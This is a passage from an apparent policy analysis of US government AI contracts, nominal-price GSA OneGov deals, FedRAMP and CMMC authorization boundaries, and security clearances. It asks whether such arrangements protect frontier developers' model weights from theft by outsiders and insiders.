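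The awards may also be worth more to a company than the money they pay. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* calls $200 million "pocket change" for Google and OpenAI but argues that the contracts represent more than revenue. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that xAI opened its products to every federal agency on the day of its award. OpenAI had launched its government business, OpenAI for Government, when it won its own award.

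A contract could change a developer's decision about security without covering the full cost. That argument works well for single controls but badly for SL5. Under the low cost estimate, $200 million of pure profit would change the decision only if the developer already valued SL5 at 86 percent or more of its cost. Under the high estimate, the threshold is 98 percent. A developer that close to adopting SL5 would probably do so soon without the contract.

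A contract can also change a decision about a security control only if it requires or rewards that control, so a contract that requires or rewards nothing beyond an enclave would not change any decision about the research servers.

### Figures that would change the result

The prices of the classified-network agreements are the most important missing figures. If one of them paid $1 billion a year and the developer spent a fifth of that on security, it would have $400 million over two years, or 28 percent of the low cost estimate. Such an agreement would pay ten times as much per year as a 2025 contract that reached its full ceiling, and there is no public evidence that one exists. But Palantir earned $809 million from the US government in a single quarter of 2026, so a software company can sell that much to the government.

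A cost estimate for one of RAND's inference-only sites would also help. If the security features of a small site cost $200 million, a single full award could pay for them. The Department would have a reason to order such a site because its own work could run there.

The ceiling's share of revenue depends on the date. When OpenAI won its award in June 2025, its annualized revenue was $10 billion, so the full ceiling would have been about 1 percent of revenue, or about 2 percent if the Department spent it in one year, as the original completion dates implied. The companies have grown since then and the ceilings have not, so the Department's money gives it less influence each year unless it buys much more.

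Agencies could also reward security with something other than contract money. Thiergart suggested giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building rules if they reach a set security level. Carnegie estimates that opening a 100-megawatt site a year earlier would be worth more than $500 million, two and a half times the ceiling of a 2025 award. If the government made SL4 or SL5 a condition, speeding up a permit or a power connection might do more for a developer's security than any of the awards.

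## Nominal-price government deals

In the months after the Defense Department signed its $200 million awards, the same developers agreed to sell AI products across the government for a dollar or less. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many shared purchases for the government, arranged these sales through OneGov, a program it launched in April 2025. GSA agrees on a price with a company, and every agency can then order at that price. GSA made nearly two dozen OneGov deals in about nine months, including with Microsoft and Uber, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

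### The offers of 2025

GSA (2025) announced OpenAI's offer on 6 August 2025, and four more AI companies had followed by November. Each price covered a whole agency, regardless of how many people worked there. One of the four, Perplexity, sells a research tool that runs on several companies' models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and is not a frontier developer.

| Company | Product | Price per agency | Term | What GSA announced about security | Announcement |
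|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year | Nothing specific | GSA, 6 August |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | $1 | Up to one year | Claude for Government supports FedRAMP High work | GSA, 12 August |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | "Through 2026" | A commercial security audit; FedRAMP High for Google's cloud products | GSA, 21 August |
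| xAI | Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 | FedRAMP and impact-level versions available as an upgrade | GSA, 25 September |
| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 | 18 months | Priority for FedRAMP's faster 20x process | GSA, 19 November |

The security entries describe the products, and none obliges a developer to protect anything else, such as the research servers that hold its core weights. The agreements contain details that the announcements omit, including standardized security terms, but those terms probably concern the agencies' information. When GSA replaced OpenAI's deal in 2026, it described its AI terms as a way to safeguard government data.

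Before its OneGov deal with OpenAI, the government had contracted to pay $191 per user per year for ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.91 million a year, compared with $1 under OneGov.

Anthropic charged nothing extra for stronger security. The reseller Carahsoft's guide, *GSA OneGov Initiative*, lists two versions of Claude at the same $1 price, one that meets FedRAMP High, for sensitive data, and one that relies on commercial standards. xAI left its accredited versions out of its 42-cent offer. GSA described them as an upgrade with more features and higher usage limits, which suggests that xAI meant to charge for them. Of the five offers, only xAI's might have required an agency to pay for accreditation.

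OpenAI's offer began almost nine months before the company announced its FedRAMP Moderate authorization. Sources told FedScoop that the low prices seemed meant to speed up adoption and push officials to approve the tools sooner.

### How the Pentagon's portal is priced

GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's portal for AI tools, opened in December 2025 and now carries Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. By the end of August 2026, 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million potential users had tried it, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The Department had planned to include Claude too, as Vincent reports, but dropped it after the dispute with Anthropic.

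The Department does not appear to have published what it pays for any of these models. The best indication of Gemini's price is TBPN Digest's *Under Secretary Emil Michael* (2025), an automated summary of an interview with the Pentagon official responsible for the platform. It gives the price as 47 cents per user, probably a garbled version of GSA's 47 cents per agency. The summary is also unreliable on other details, such as placing the platform on classified networks when the Department of War certified the tools for controlled unclassified information. The difference in price matters little here, because Google would receive $1.4 million at 47 cents for each of 3 million users and only 47 cents at the per-agency price.

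eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* gives a different account of the funding, describing the platform as the result of Google's $200 million award. Both accounts could be right if the award paid for engineering and the OneGov price covered the licenses. The Department had obligated only about $2 million to Google when it signed the award, so the public figures support at most about $3.4 million for Google, unless the Department has since added money.

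Less is known about the other two models. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* links ChatGPT Mil to a 2025 enterprise agreement but gives no price for it or for Grok. The Department has asked Congress for money to keep supporting the platform in fiscal 2027, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*. Some of that money could go to the developers as payment for use.

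Michael also said in the interview that the main difficulty of the launch was keeping the Department's queries out of the data Google uses to train its general models. Google's engineers set up dedicated war rooms for launch day. All of this work protected the Department's information, and Google appears to have done it for very little money.

Developers also bear the cost of delays. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the portal in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived almost two months later, and OpenAI presumably had to keep people working on it in the meantime.

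### Who pays when the price is a dollar

A developer that charges each agency a dollar has no margin to recover the cost of accreditation. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. If every order had cost $1, the companies would have earned about $120 in total.

The companies also promised services that cost money to provide. xAI committed dedicated engineers to help agencies, Anthropic promised technical support, and OpenAI offered training. So the developer pays to protect the government's data and the agency gets that protection almost free, which is the opposite of the usual idea that a contract subsidizes security.

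The size of this reverse subsidy is hard to estimate. GSA claimed in September 2026 that its AI agreements had saved the government about $1.4 billion and given some 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, which is $400 per employee. The claimed savings are about 175 times what the Defense Department had obligated at signing on all four of its 2025 awards. The companies did not lose $1.4 billion, because many agencies would never have bought AI for their whole staff at the old price, and people who have access to a tool may not use it. The companies' actual cost is for computing, support and accreditation, and none of them has published it.

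The burden also differs between companies. Google already had FedRAMP High for its cloud products, so adding Gemini may have required little new security work. OpenAI had to get its authorization while the $1 price was in effect.

For a developer with billions in revenue, the money lost on a nominal-price deal is probably a smaller problem than the demand on its security staff. Experienced security engineers are scarce, and they cannot work on the research servers while they are preparing a government enclave for assessment. Nobody has measured whether these deals divert engineers in this way, but such a deal could leave the core weights slightly less secure than no deal at all.

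### Why developers accepted

The companies publicly gave mostly civic reasons for their offers. In *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025), OpenAI described its offer as support for the Trump administration's AI plans. In *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government*, Anthropic cited the public interest and invited other companies to do the same.

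Michael was blunter about the commercial motive. He saw the 47-cent price as a way for Google to win a customer and learn what the military would use AI for, and he expected to pay market rates later. There was already some evidence that cheap access leads to real sales. The Transportation Department chose Google's office software under a five-year, $89 million contract, which executives at Google and Carahsoft credited to savings from Google's OneGov deal. That deal offered a 71 percent discount, though, so the contract is weaker evidence about products that cost almost nothing.

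Some of the benefits were political. PYMNTS suggested that the companies might gain goodwill while the government debated how to regulate them, as well as useful feedback from federal workers. A company whose product officials already use may also have more say in the government's AI standards. That seems plausible, but none of the five companies gave it as a reason, and there is no public example of a security standard that changed because of a OneGov deal.

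The government could also make accreditation cheaper for companies by speeding up the review, even if it pays none of the cost. GSA credited the 20x process with easing Perplexity's entry into the federal market, and the process is meant to cut approval from months to weeks, according to FedScoop (2025).

A developer can reuse an accreditation, which is the best reply to the worry about a reverse subsidy. Once a service has FedRAMP authorization, the developer can sell it to agencies that pay more than a nominal price. On this view, the dollar deals were a promotion, and the security work was an investment that later sales would pay back.

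### What followed in 2026

None of the five offers simply lapsed. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had switched to charging for use, while Google was still charging 47 cents.

| Company | Original end date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | 50 percent off usage prices from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028, with no minimum order |
| Anthropic | 10 August 2026, extended to 31 October | 40 percent off usage prices, with no minimum order |
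| Google | 30 September 2026, extended to 15 November | Same price, extended again to 28 February 2027 |
| xAI | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| Perplexity | About May 2027 | Not yet due |

Three FedScoop articles give the new terms: *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*; *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*; and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* gives the original end date of Anthropic's deal. GSA also began charging agencies for USAi, its own AI platform, which had been free.

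The new prices are no longer nominal, but they are still discounted. OpenAI is waiving its usual license fee of $15 per user per month. It says over a million government employees have access to ChatGPT. For a million users, the waiver alone is worth $180 million a year at list price.

The bet on later sales has therefore partly succeeded. The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) reports, using Anthropic's own figures, that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations use Claude and that weekly users of Claude for Government have risen about eightfold since February. The Department of Health and Human Services also plans to award Anthropic a contract without competition. Nobody has published what agencies actually pay, and Google's OneGov price does not yet reflect Michael's market rates.

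Anthropic expects the discounts to save the government $1 billion, which gives a rough idea of the income it hopes for. If the savings come entirely from the 40 percent discount, the usage would cost $2.5 billion at list price and governments would pay $1.5 billion, more than seven times the ceiling of a 2025 defense award. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate and did not say how many years it covers. If it covers two, the yearly income would be about 1.6 percent of the $47 billion a year that Anthropic reported in May. Most of it would come from civilian, state and local buyers.

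The reply about reusing accreditation is also fairly convincing. OpenAI's new discount covers its FedRAMP-authorized versions, and state, local and tribal governments can buy at the same price. Anthropic's case is more striking because it lost its defense business and could still sell the accredited Claude for Government to civilian agencies.

Recovering the cost may still take a lot of sales. For example, a developer that spent $20 million on an accredited enclave and keeps 20 percent of what agencies pay as profit needs $100 million in sales to break even. If it charges half price, agencies must use AI worth $200 million at list prices. A developer that is willing to wait will probably recover the cost.

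### A reason to comply without the means

OpenAI earned its FedRAMP authorization while selling ChatGPT to agencies for $1. So the government can get a developer to do security work without paying for it, because the developer wants access to the market more than it wants the first year's income. A rich company can fund that work itself, but a smaller one may have to take the money from other security work or stay out of the market.

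An agency that pays a dollar also has little payment to withhold if it wants more from the vendor. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, told FedScoop that he needed a statement of work written for his own agency and "the hammer" to enforce it. OneGov's shared terms make it harder to get either. Agencies that have come to depend on promotional prices will find it even harder to leave.

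Charging by usage brings in money but does not direct it toward security. FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*, an opinion piece by a former Pentagon customer experience officer, argues that such contracts pay a company more when its customers use more text, regardless of the results. The article also describes an April 2026 executive order that makes fixed-price contracts the default and requires a written justification for larger cost-reimbursement contracts. The order makes the government less likely to reimburse a developer's security overhead directly.

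GSA could have accepted a smaller discount and required developers to spend the difference on protecting their core weights. With a 40 percent discount, an agency pays $60 for usage that costs $100 at list price. With a 30 percent discount, it would pay $70, and the developer would spend the extra $10 on protecting its weights. Based on Anthropic's estimate of government demand, the extra money would total $250 million, more than a defense award would provide even if paid in full. Agencies would have paid about a sixth more for their AI. Neither GSA nor the companies have publicly suggested such a trade.

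## Whether protection stops at the edge of the government system

Assessors examine what lies inside the authorization boundary, whatever an agency pays. A developer that wants government business has to decide how much of the company to put inside that boundary, and most of its incentives favor as little as possible.

### How a company draws the boundary

Federal policy leaves agencies plenty of room to decide where a system's boundary falls. The White House budget office defines the boundary as all the components of the system an official will authorize, excluding connected systems with their own authorizations. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) quotes a footnote to that definition, which gives agencies "significant flexibility in determining what constitutes an information system."

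FedRAMP struggled to be more exact about cloud services. Its draft guidance never became final because the people it consulted could not agree on how much protection different kinds of data needed, according to Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud companies. In April 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* proposed a short test instead. A version of that test has applied to new 20x approvals since July 2026, and other providers must follow it by their first assessment of 2027.

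FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include in its assessment everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider itself decides what meets this test and documents the result. The rules are meant to keep boundaries drawn "narrowly enough" to avoid needless review, and Schellman tells cloud companies that FedRAMP does not want them to spend time hardening services outside the boundary.

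For an AI company, the servers that run the model for agencies are clearly inside the government system's boundary, along with the stored conversations and the staff who administer the servers, while payroll is outside. The research cluster is harder to place because it never handles an agency's documents, but it produces the model's weights, so tampering there would carry over into the government's version. On a broad reading, the cluster therefore belongs inside because it can affect the integrity of federal data.

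A developer could reply that it tests every finished model before release, so tampering is possible but not *likely* to harm an agency's data. The abandoned draft guidance also favored the narrow reading. According to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Releases New Draft Authorization Boundary Guidance*, the draft said corporate email and development environments could stay outside the boundary, but placed login systems, security tools and encryption keys inside it. The narrow reading will probably prevail, because the developer first decides where the boundary falls and has little reason to submit its most sensitive systems for inspection.

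### Enclaves in the defense industry

Defense contractors had to decide how much of their company to secure before AI developers faced the same choice. The Defense Department's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024), which explains how to decide what an assessment covers, tells a company to sort its equipment, staff and buildings by their relation to controlled unclassified information (CUI). Systems that process, store or transmit CUI must meet every requirement. Systems that protect them, such as a monitoring tool, must meet the requirements relevant to that job. A system is out of scope if it cannot handle CUI, does not protect it, and is separated from it, for example by a firewall. The assessor does not examine such a system and the company need not document it, but the company must be ready to explain why CUI cannot reach it.

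The guide quotes NIST as allowing a company to isolate CUI because doing so protects it adequately and lets the company "avoid increasing the organization's security posture to a level beyond that which it requires" for its own purposes. The rules were therefore written to let the rest of the firm keep its existing security. The strictest controls can cover even less of the firm, because DoD guidance for CMMC Level 3 allows a small, more restricted enclave inside the Level 2 one.

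Singh (2026), in *How CMMC enclaves cut your assessment scope by 60–70%*, estimates that a good enclave also cuts the cost of the assessment by 20 to 45 percent. A larger company would save $24,000 to $53,000 every three years on a Level 2 assessment, which the Department estimates at about $118,000. Singh writes for a vendor in this market, so the estimate needs some caution. The company probably saves more by not having to bring the computers and staff outside the enclave up to standard.

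Lazarus Alliance's *CMMC Enclave vs Enterprise* draws on 47 assessments. The median assessment took 17 business days, and 89 percent required additional evidence. The firm found that scope drives cost, duration and the density of problems, and it advises companies to settle the boundary before they start expensive repairs. All the cases come from one firm, so they may not represent the industry.

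Some contractors certify the whole company rather than just an enclave. According to GraVoc's *CMMC Level 2 Enclave vs Enterprise* (2026), most contractors default to this approach when they first consider CMMC because they don't want to worry about where their CUI is. An enclave also takes considerable engineering to separate, monitor and maintain, according to ISACA's *CMMC as a Business Design Decision Part 2*. Some firms go further and set up a separate legal entity for defense work.

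Certifying everything makes sense for a forty-person machine shop whose military drawings pass through every office. At a frontier developer, few employees ever need to see government data, which reaches the company through a product that can run on separate servers. Certifying only an enclave therefore saves a developer much more than it saves the machine shop.

A company can even earn a certificate with an enclave it never uses. TrustedSec's *A Vault With No Treasure* advises subcontractors asked for a certification they don't need to build the simplest enclave that could handle CUI if they ever received any. A frontier developer could do the same if its contract required only a certificate.

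### From the training cluster to the government cloud

During training, a developer regularly saves the unfinished weights in files called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The developer then copies the finished weights to storage that researchers use for tests and further training, to the servers for ordinary customers, and to the systems where agencies use the model.

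| Where the weights rest | Who runs it | Does an assessor look there for the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster, with its checkpoints | Developer, often on rented machines | Only if the developer puts it in scope |
| Research storage and internal tools | Developer | Only if in scope, though shared login or monitoring tools may be |
| Service for ordinary customers | Developer or cloud provider | Usually not, though commercial auditors may |
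| Storage where a new version waits for transfer | Developer or cloud provider | Depends on where the provider draws the line |
| Unclassified government cloud | Cloud provider, or developer for its own product | Yes, under FedRAMP and, for defense use, DISA |
| Secret or Top Secret cloud | Cleared cloud or contractor staff | Yes, through DISA or the agency |
| Agency's own machine | Agency or its contractor | Yes, through the agency's own authorization |

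Agencies' own machines need a separate entry because FedRAMP excludes software that companies deliver for installation on them. Assessors get involved at about the point where government data enters a system. By then the developer has already stored the weights in several places, including the ones that hold the master copy.

In their footnote on approved cloud services, Mitch and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude as examples of models that agencies can access without the full controls applying to the developers' internal systems. Their point is about what the rules allow and doesn't show that either company's internal security is weak, since a developer can adopt the same controls voluntarily.

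OpenAI later received its own FedRAMP authorization, but that does not seem to change this, since OpenAI announced it for two products and did not mention the systems that train the models behind them.

Mitch and colleagues thought that extending protection to the developer would require a new rule. They proposed that the council that writes federal purchasing rules add a clause requiring secure development of any AI system that agencies buy. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act takes a similar approach to defense purchases.

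### The arrangements of the four developers

The best evidence of how separate Anthropic is from its classified deployment comes from its lawsuit against the government. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems. The government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. According to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*, an Anthropic executive named Ramasamy declared that this was impossible because Claude ran on an isolated system that an outside contractor managed, and Anthropic lost all access once it was installed. In April, Anthropic told an appeals court much the same and added that it had no visibility into the deployed model, as Newsday (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)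 reported.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but if it is accurate, the contractor's guards, network and monitoring protect a copy of Claude that Anthropic cannot see. The separation meant to reassure the Pentagon also keeps these protections from reaching the research servers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first to provide custom models to national security customers. Developers commonly make a custom model by taking a copy of existing weights and training it further. If Anthropic used unclassified data for that step, it could have worked on its ordinary servers. If it used classified documents, it had to work on a system accredited for them, and an assessor would have examined a place where training happens. But the accreditation would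 have protected only the modified copy, not the original weights.

OpenAI stays closer to its classified deployment because it controls its safeguards. The company says it runs and updates the classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Updates have to move from OpenAI to the classified system, so the government probably scrutinizes some of the company's engineers, code and procedures. A cloud provider would still host the model. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that, at the time of the deal, OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, although OpenAI and Amazon had just announced a partnership.

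OpenAI also expects to join a Defense Department working group with other developers and cloud providers. Security practices could spread through the group, but the topics OpenAI lists for it are emerging AI capabilities, privacy and national security challenges.

Google runs its own accredited cloud, so Gemini's weights can go from training to government use without leaving the company. That makes Google the most likely of the four to benefit from shared staff, buildings and login systems. How much it benefits depends on whether the machines that train Gemini are run by the same administrators and with the same tools as the accredited cloud, since Google could keep the two separate.

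The Defense Department lists xAI's Grok under the name Starshield, which is also SpaceX's name for its government satellite business. If SpaceX runs Grok on systems it already uses for defense work, the Department could have an accredited version of Grok without any change to the cluster that trains it.

### Ways that protection could spread

Shared defenses are the best-documented way for protection to reach the rest of a company. The DoD guide's examples of what an assessment covers include enterprise-wide network administrators, office buildings, and security operations centers, the teams that watch a company's systems for intruders. It also mentions centers that serve several business units. If a developer has one login system for all its staff, it has to secure that system to protect the enclave, and researchers who can open the core weights will use the improved system too.

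The assessor tests a shared system only on the job it does for the enclave, so a security team that watches the enclave closely could pass even if it watches the research cluster badly. A developer can also buy separate tools for the enclave, which keeps the tools it uses elsewhere out of the assessment. OpenAI mentions "FedRAMP account management and backend infrastructure" for its government service, which suggests some separation, but this seems to refer to customers' accounts, not to how OpenAI's own staff log in.

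**Code and build systems.** A build system turns source code into the programs that a company runs. An attacker who controls it can slip malicious code into everything it produces, so a build system that serves a government product is arguably in scope. Making it more secure would also help protect every other product that uses it. OpenAI aims to keep its FedRAMP products as close as possible to its commercial ones, so they probably share a lot of code.

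The benefit to core weights is less certain. Researchers may not use the same build tools as the product teams, and the weights are data files that a build system does not need to store. The argument for this route is based on how software companies generally work, not on a documented improvement at a frontier developer.

**An accountable official.** The senior official who vouches for a company's CMMC controls each year might take an interest in the security of the whole company, which would help protect the core weights. But the official vouches only for the systems the company put in scope, so one who is worried about signing a false statement has a reason to keep the scope small. This route has the weakest evidence.

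A duty to report break-ins can push a company to improve its monitoring everywhere. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now requires cloud companies to report only security incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Previously, a potential loss was enough to require a report. If a spy copied the core weights from a research server without putting any agency's data at risk, the developer would not have to report it to FedRAMP.

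Under the mandatory regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch for high-risk models, a developer would have to report significant incidents, including data theft, within 72 hours, wherever in the company they happened. Inspectors would visit and compare the developer's security plan with its actual practices, including in its training pipelines.

### Why a company-wide upgrade slows research more

Security controls limited to an enclave slow only the people who work in it. MNS Group's *CMMC Enclave CMMC Assessment* notes that employees who do not handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) typically stay outside the enclave and are not subject to the full set of requirements. Suppose a developer has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 50 work in a government enclave, and that strict controls take half an hour a day from each affected person. Controls limited to the enclave would take 25 hours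 of work a day, while the same controls across the company would take 1,000 hours, the equivalent of 125 full-time people.

Requiring a second person to approve each copy of the weights is also easier in an enclave than in research. In an enclave, the weights change only when a new version arrives, perhaps once a month, so approvals take little staff time. Researchers constantly copy checkpoints to compare versions, start new experiments and share results. If they made 500 copies a day and each approval took ten minutes of staff time, approvals would take more than 80 hours a day, and experiments would stall waiting for them.

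Limits on outgoing data have an even more uneven effect. A server that answers questions sends out text, which is tiny next to a file of weights, so the developer could cap its outgoing traffic tightly enough that copying the weights would take months, and users would barely notice. The same cap would stop researchers' work, because they routinely move whole sets of weights and large amounts of training data between machines. A developer could put the cap around a whole research site instead, but that brings back the difficulty of training across several sites.

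Prompt software updates, hardware login keys and a filter on malicious web addresses stop many ordinary attacks and barely slow researchers, so they can cover the whole company without much complaint. The controls that would most hinder a state intelligence service or a dishonest engineer also slow research, and a defense contract gives a developer no reason to accept that delay outside the enclave. The less disruptive controls are therefore much more likely to spread than the ones that SL4 and SL5 require.

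### The document that would settle it

The best evidence would be a description of each developer's authorization boundary that covers its training systems. Part of this exists for OpenAI's FedRAMP service. OpenAI says agencies can read the service's Minimum Assessment Scope in an online portal. The scope should identify every system the company counted as part of the service, and FedRAMP requires providers to explain how information flows between those systems.

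The public gets much less information. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), which cover entry-level 20x approvals, call for providers to publish items such as their assessor's name and a link to the portal. OpenAI's entry in FedRAMP's public marketplace gives the status and grade of its approval. According to FedRAMP, the 2026 rules also rely less on a single diagram of the boundary. Even an agency official may therefore have to work out the boundary from several documents.

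A useful description would list each place the developer stores model weights, starting with the training clusters, and whether it is inside or outside the government system. It would also name the login, build and monitoring systems that the government service shares with research, and state whether the controls the assessor tested also operate on the research side. The developer could do this in general terms without revealing enough detail to guide attackers.

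If the system's boundary included the training clusters and research storage, the government's requirements would apply to the core weights. If it included only the government service, any protection for the core weights would depend on shared tools or the developer's own choices. A boundary that included a company-wide login system but not research storage would improve protection against stolen passwords but do little to stop an engineer from copying files.

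FedRAMP's rules already allow providers to include some of this information. A provider may add a supplement about systems outside its service, so long as it marks them clearly and keeps them separate. An agency could ask a developer for such a supplement on its training systems before it signs an authorization. FedRAMP would not certify those systems, so the agency would have only the developer's own account, without an assessor's findings, but that is more than the public has now. The equivalent records for classified deployments are security plans, which agencies are unlikely to release, so any public account of those boundaries would probably have to come from the developers.

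## Government-paid clearances and insider risk

An authorization boundary covers people as well as machines. The government investigates anyone who needs to see classified information inside it and pays for the investigations, so clearances are among the clearest benefits a developer gets free with classified work. But they help protect the core weights only if the people who can copy the weights are cleared.

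### Why insiders matter

Most defenses protect against break-ins and do little to stop an engineer who already has permission to read the weights. Such an engineer might steal them for money, out of resentment, or because a foreign government has threatened relatives at home.

Some insiders help spies without knowing it. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI's security training includes a scenario in which a stranger who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground and asks an employee about work turns out to be a spy.

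Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in January 2026 a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with permanent US residence, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with him and tried to hire him for an AI start-up in the kingdom. The allegations are unproven, and his lawyer noted that he is charged only under a recording law, not with stealing secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

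Neither case, as reported, involved model weights. But NDTV reports that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that some staff had been warning about lax controls since before ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who concluded that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can reach. A clearance checks the employee but doesn't change what they can reach.

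### What investigators check

A clearance applicant fills in a long form about jobs, homes, relatives, debts, drug use, arrests, and foreign contacts and travel. For a Secret clearance, investigators mostly compare the answers with official records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) sells many of the checks separately to other agencies. According to its price list (DCSA, 2025), a credit report costs $12, a search of the FBI's investigation files $24, and an interview with someone who knows the applicant $424. If something in a Secret applicant's record looks wrong, an extra interview costs $1,056.

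Officials called adjudicators then decide whether the person is trustworthy enough, using government-wide guidelines on matters such as money, foreign influence, criminal conduct and honesty. Several of these are directly relevant to the theft of model weights, since heavy debts make an engineer easier to bribe and close relatives living under a hostile government make an engineer easier to threaten.

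Until the early 2020s, the government repeated the investigation every several years. It has since moved to continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check cleared people against criminal, financial and terrorism records and alert security staff to new problems. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for people with clearances. The system can flag an arrest or an unpaid debt, but it does not monitor what an employee does on the company's computers.

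Officials are also struggling to keep up with the alerts. The number of alert cases waiting for investigators rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which tracks vetting across the government.

### Who pays, and how long it takes

An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor a clearance application, according to the consultancy USFCR's guide *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, and the job has to require classified access. A developer without classified work therefore cannot get its staff cleared. Offering to pay would not help, because DCSA sells background investigations only to agencies.

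For contractors that qualify, the government pays for clearances, which therefore depend on federal budgets. During a government shutdown, DCSA warned that industry investigations would be "severely halted or degraded," according to a news report reposted in an online forum under the title *BI industry could take up to “3 months”, return to normal caseload*.

The prices below are the Defense Department's rates from October 2026 and include the adjudicators' decision. The waiting times are averages for contractors in the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

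| Clearance | Price | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | $735 | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | $6,240 | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Continuous vetting adds $94.80 a year for each person.

Other published waiting times look shorter, mainly because officials counted differently. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret two quarters earlier, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's figure of 60 days for high-risk investigations, which include Top Secret, excludes both the slowest tenth and the whole decision stage. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) notes that the council's overall averages also mix contractors with a very large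 number of military recruits.

Some people can start work on a preliminary decision. For those who can't, the wait can cost an employer far more than the investigation would. If an engineer who costs $400,000 a year (an illustrative figure) had nothing else to do for 243 days, the developer would lose about $266,000, more than 40 times the price of the investigation. The real loss should be much smaller, because an AI developer can usually give that engineer commercial work in the meantime.

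### What 100 clearances are worth

The table estimates what the government would spend on a developer with 100 cleared employees. It assumes that every case is routine, that everyone is in continuous vetting all year, and that the developer replaces 20 of the 100 each year with people who need a new investigation.

| Mix of clearances | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| All Secret | $82,980 | $24,180 |
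| Half Secret, half Top Secret | $358,230 | $79,230 |
| All Top Secret | $633,480 | $134,280 |

Investigating someone's time abroad adds $990, so staff with foreign ties would raise these sums. Even so, the most expensive first year costs less than employing two security staff at $400,000 each. OpenAI has advertised for a senior insider-threat investigator at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). That salary would pay for 37 to 80 Top Secret investigations.

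A clearance is worth more to a developer than its price, though. A private firm can buy a credit report and interview former colleagues, but it can't search the files of the FBI or the intelligence agencies. If those files link an applicant to a foreign intelligence service, the developer has no way to find out except through the clearance process.

### What the facility clearance adds

A facility clearance brings ongoing duties. The facility security officer manages the cleared staff's applications, reports changes in their circumstances, and acts as the government's contact. The insider-threat program must combine warning signs from different parts of the company, such as personnel, legal and computer security, because a large debt, a sudden resignation and a burst of late-night downloads might each look harmless to the department that notices it. The company must report signs that a cleared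 employee may be a risk, and it must monitor what users do on its classified systems.

These duties could help protect core weights if the developer ran one insider-risk program for everyone, but the rules don't require that. A researcher without a clearance could copy the weights without triggering any safeguard the government requires.

Even for cleared staff, the company's security officer may learn of a problem late. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors told DCSA that the agency sometimes contacts employees directly about continuous vetting alerts and involves the officer only later.

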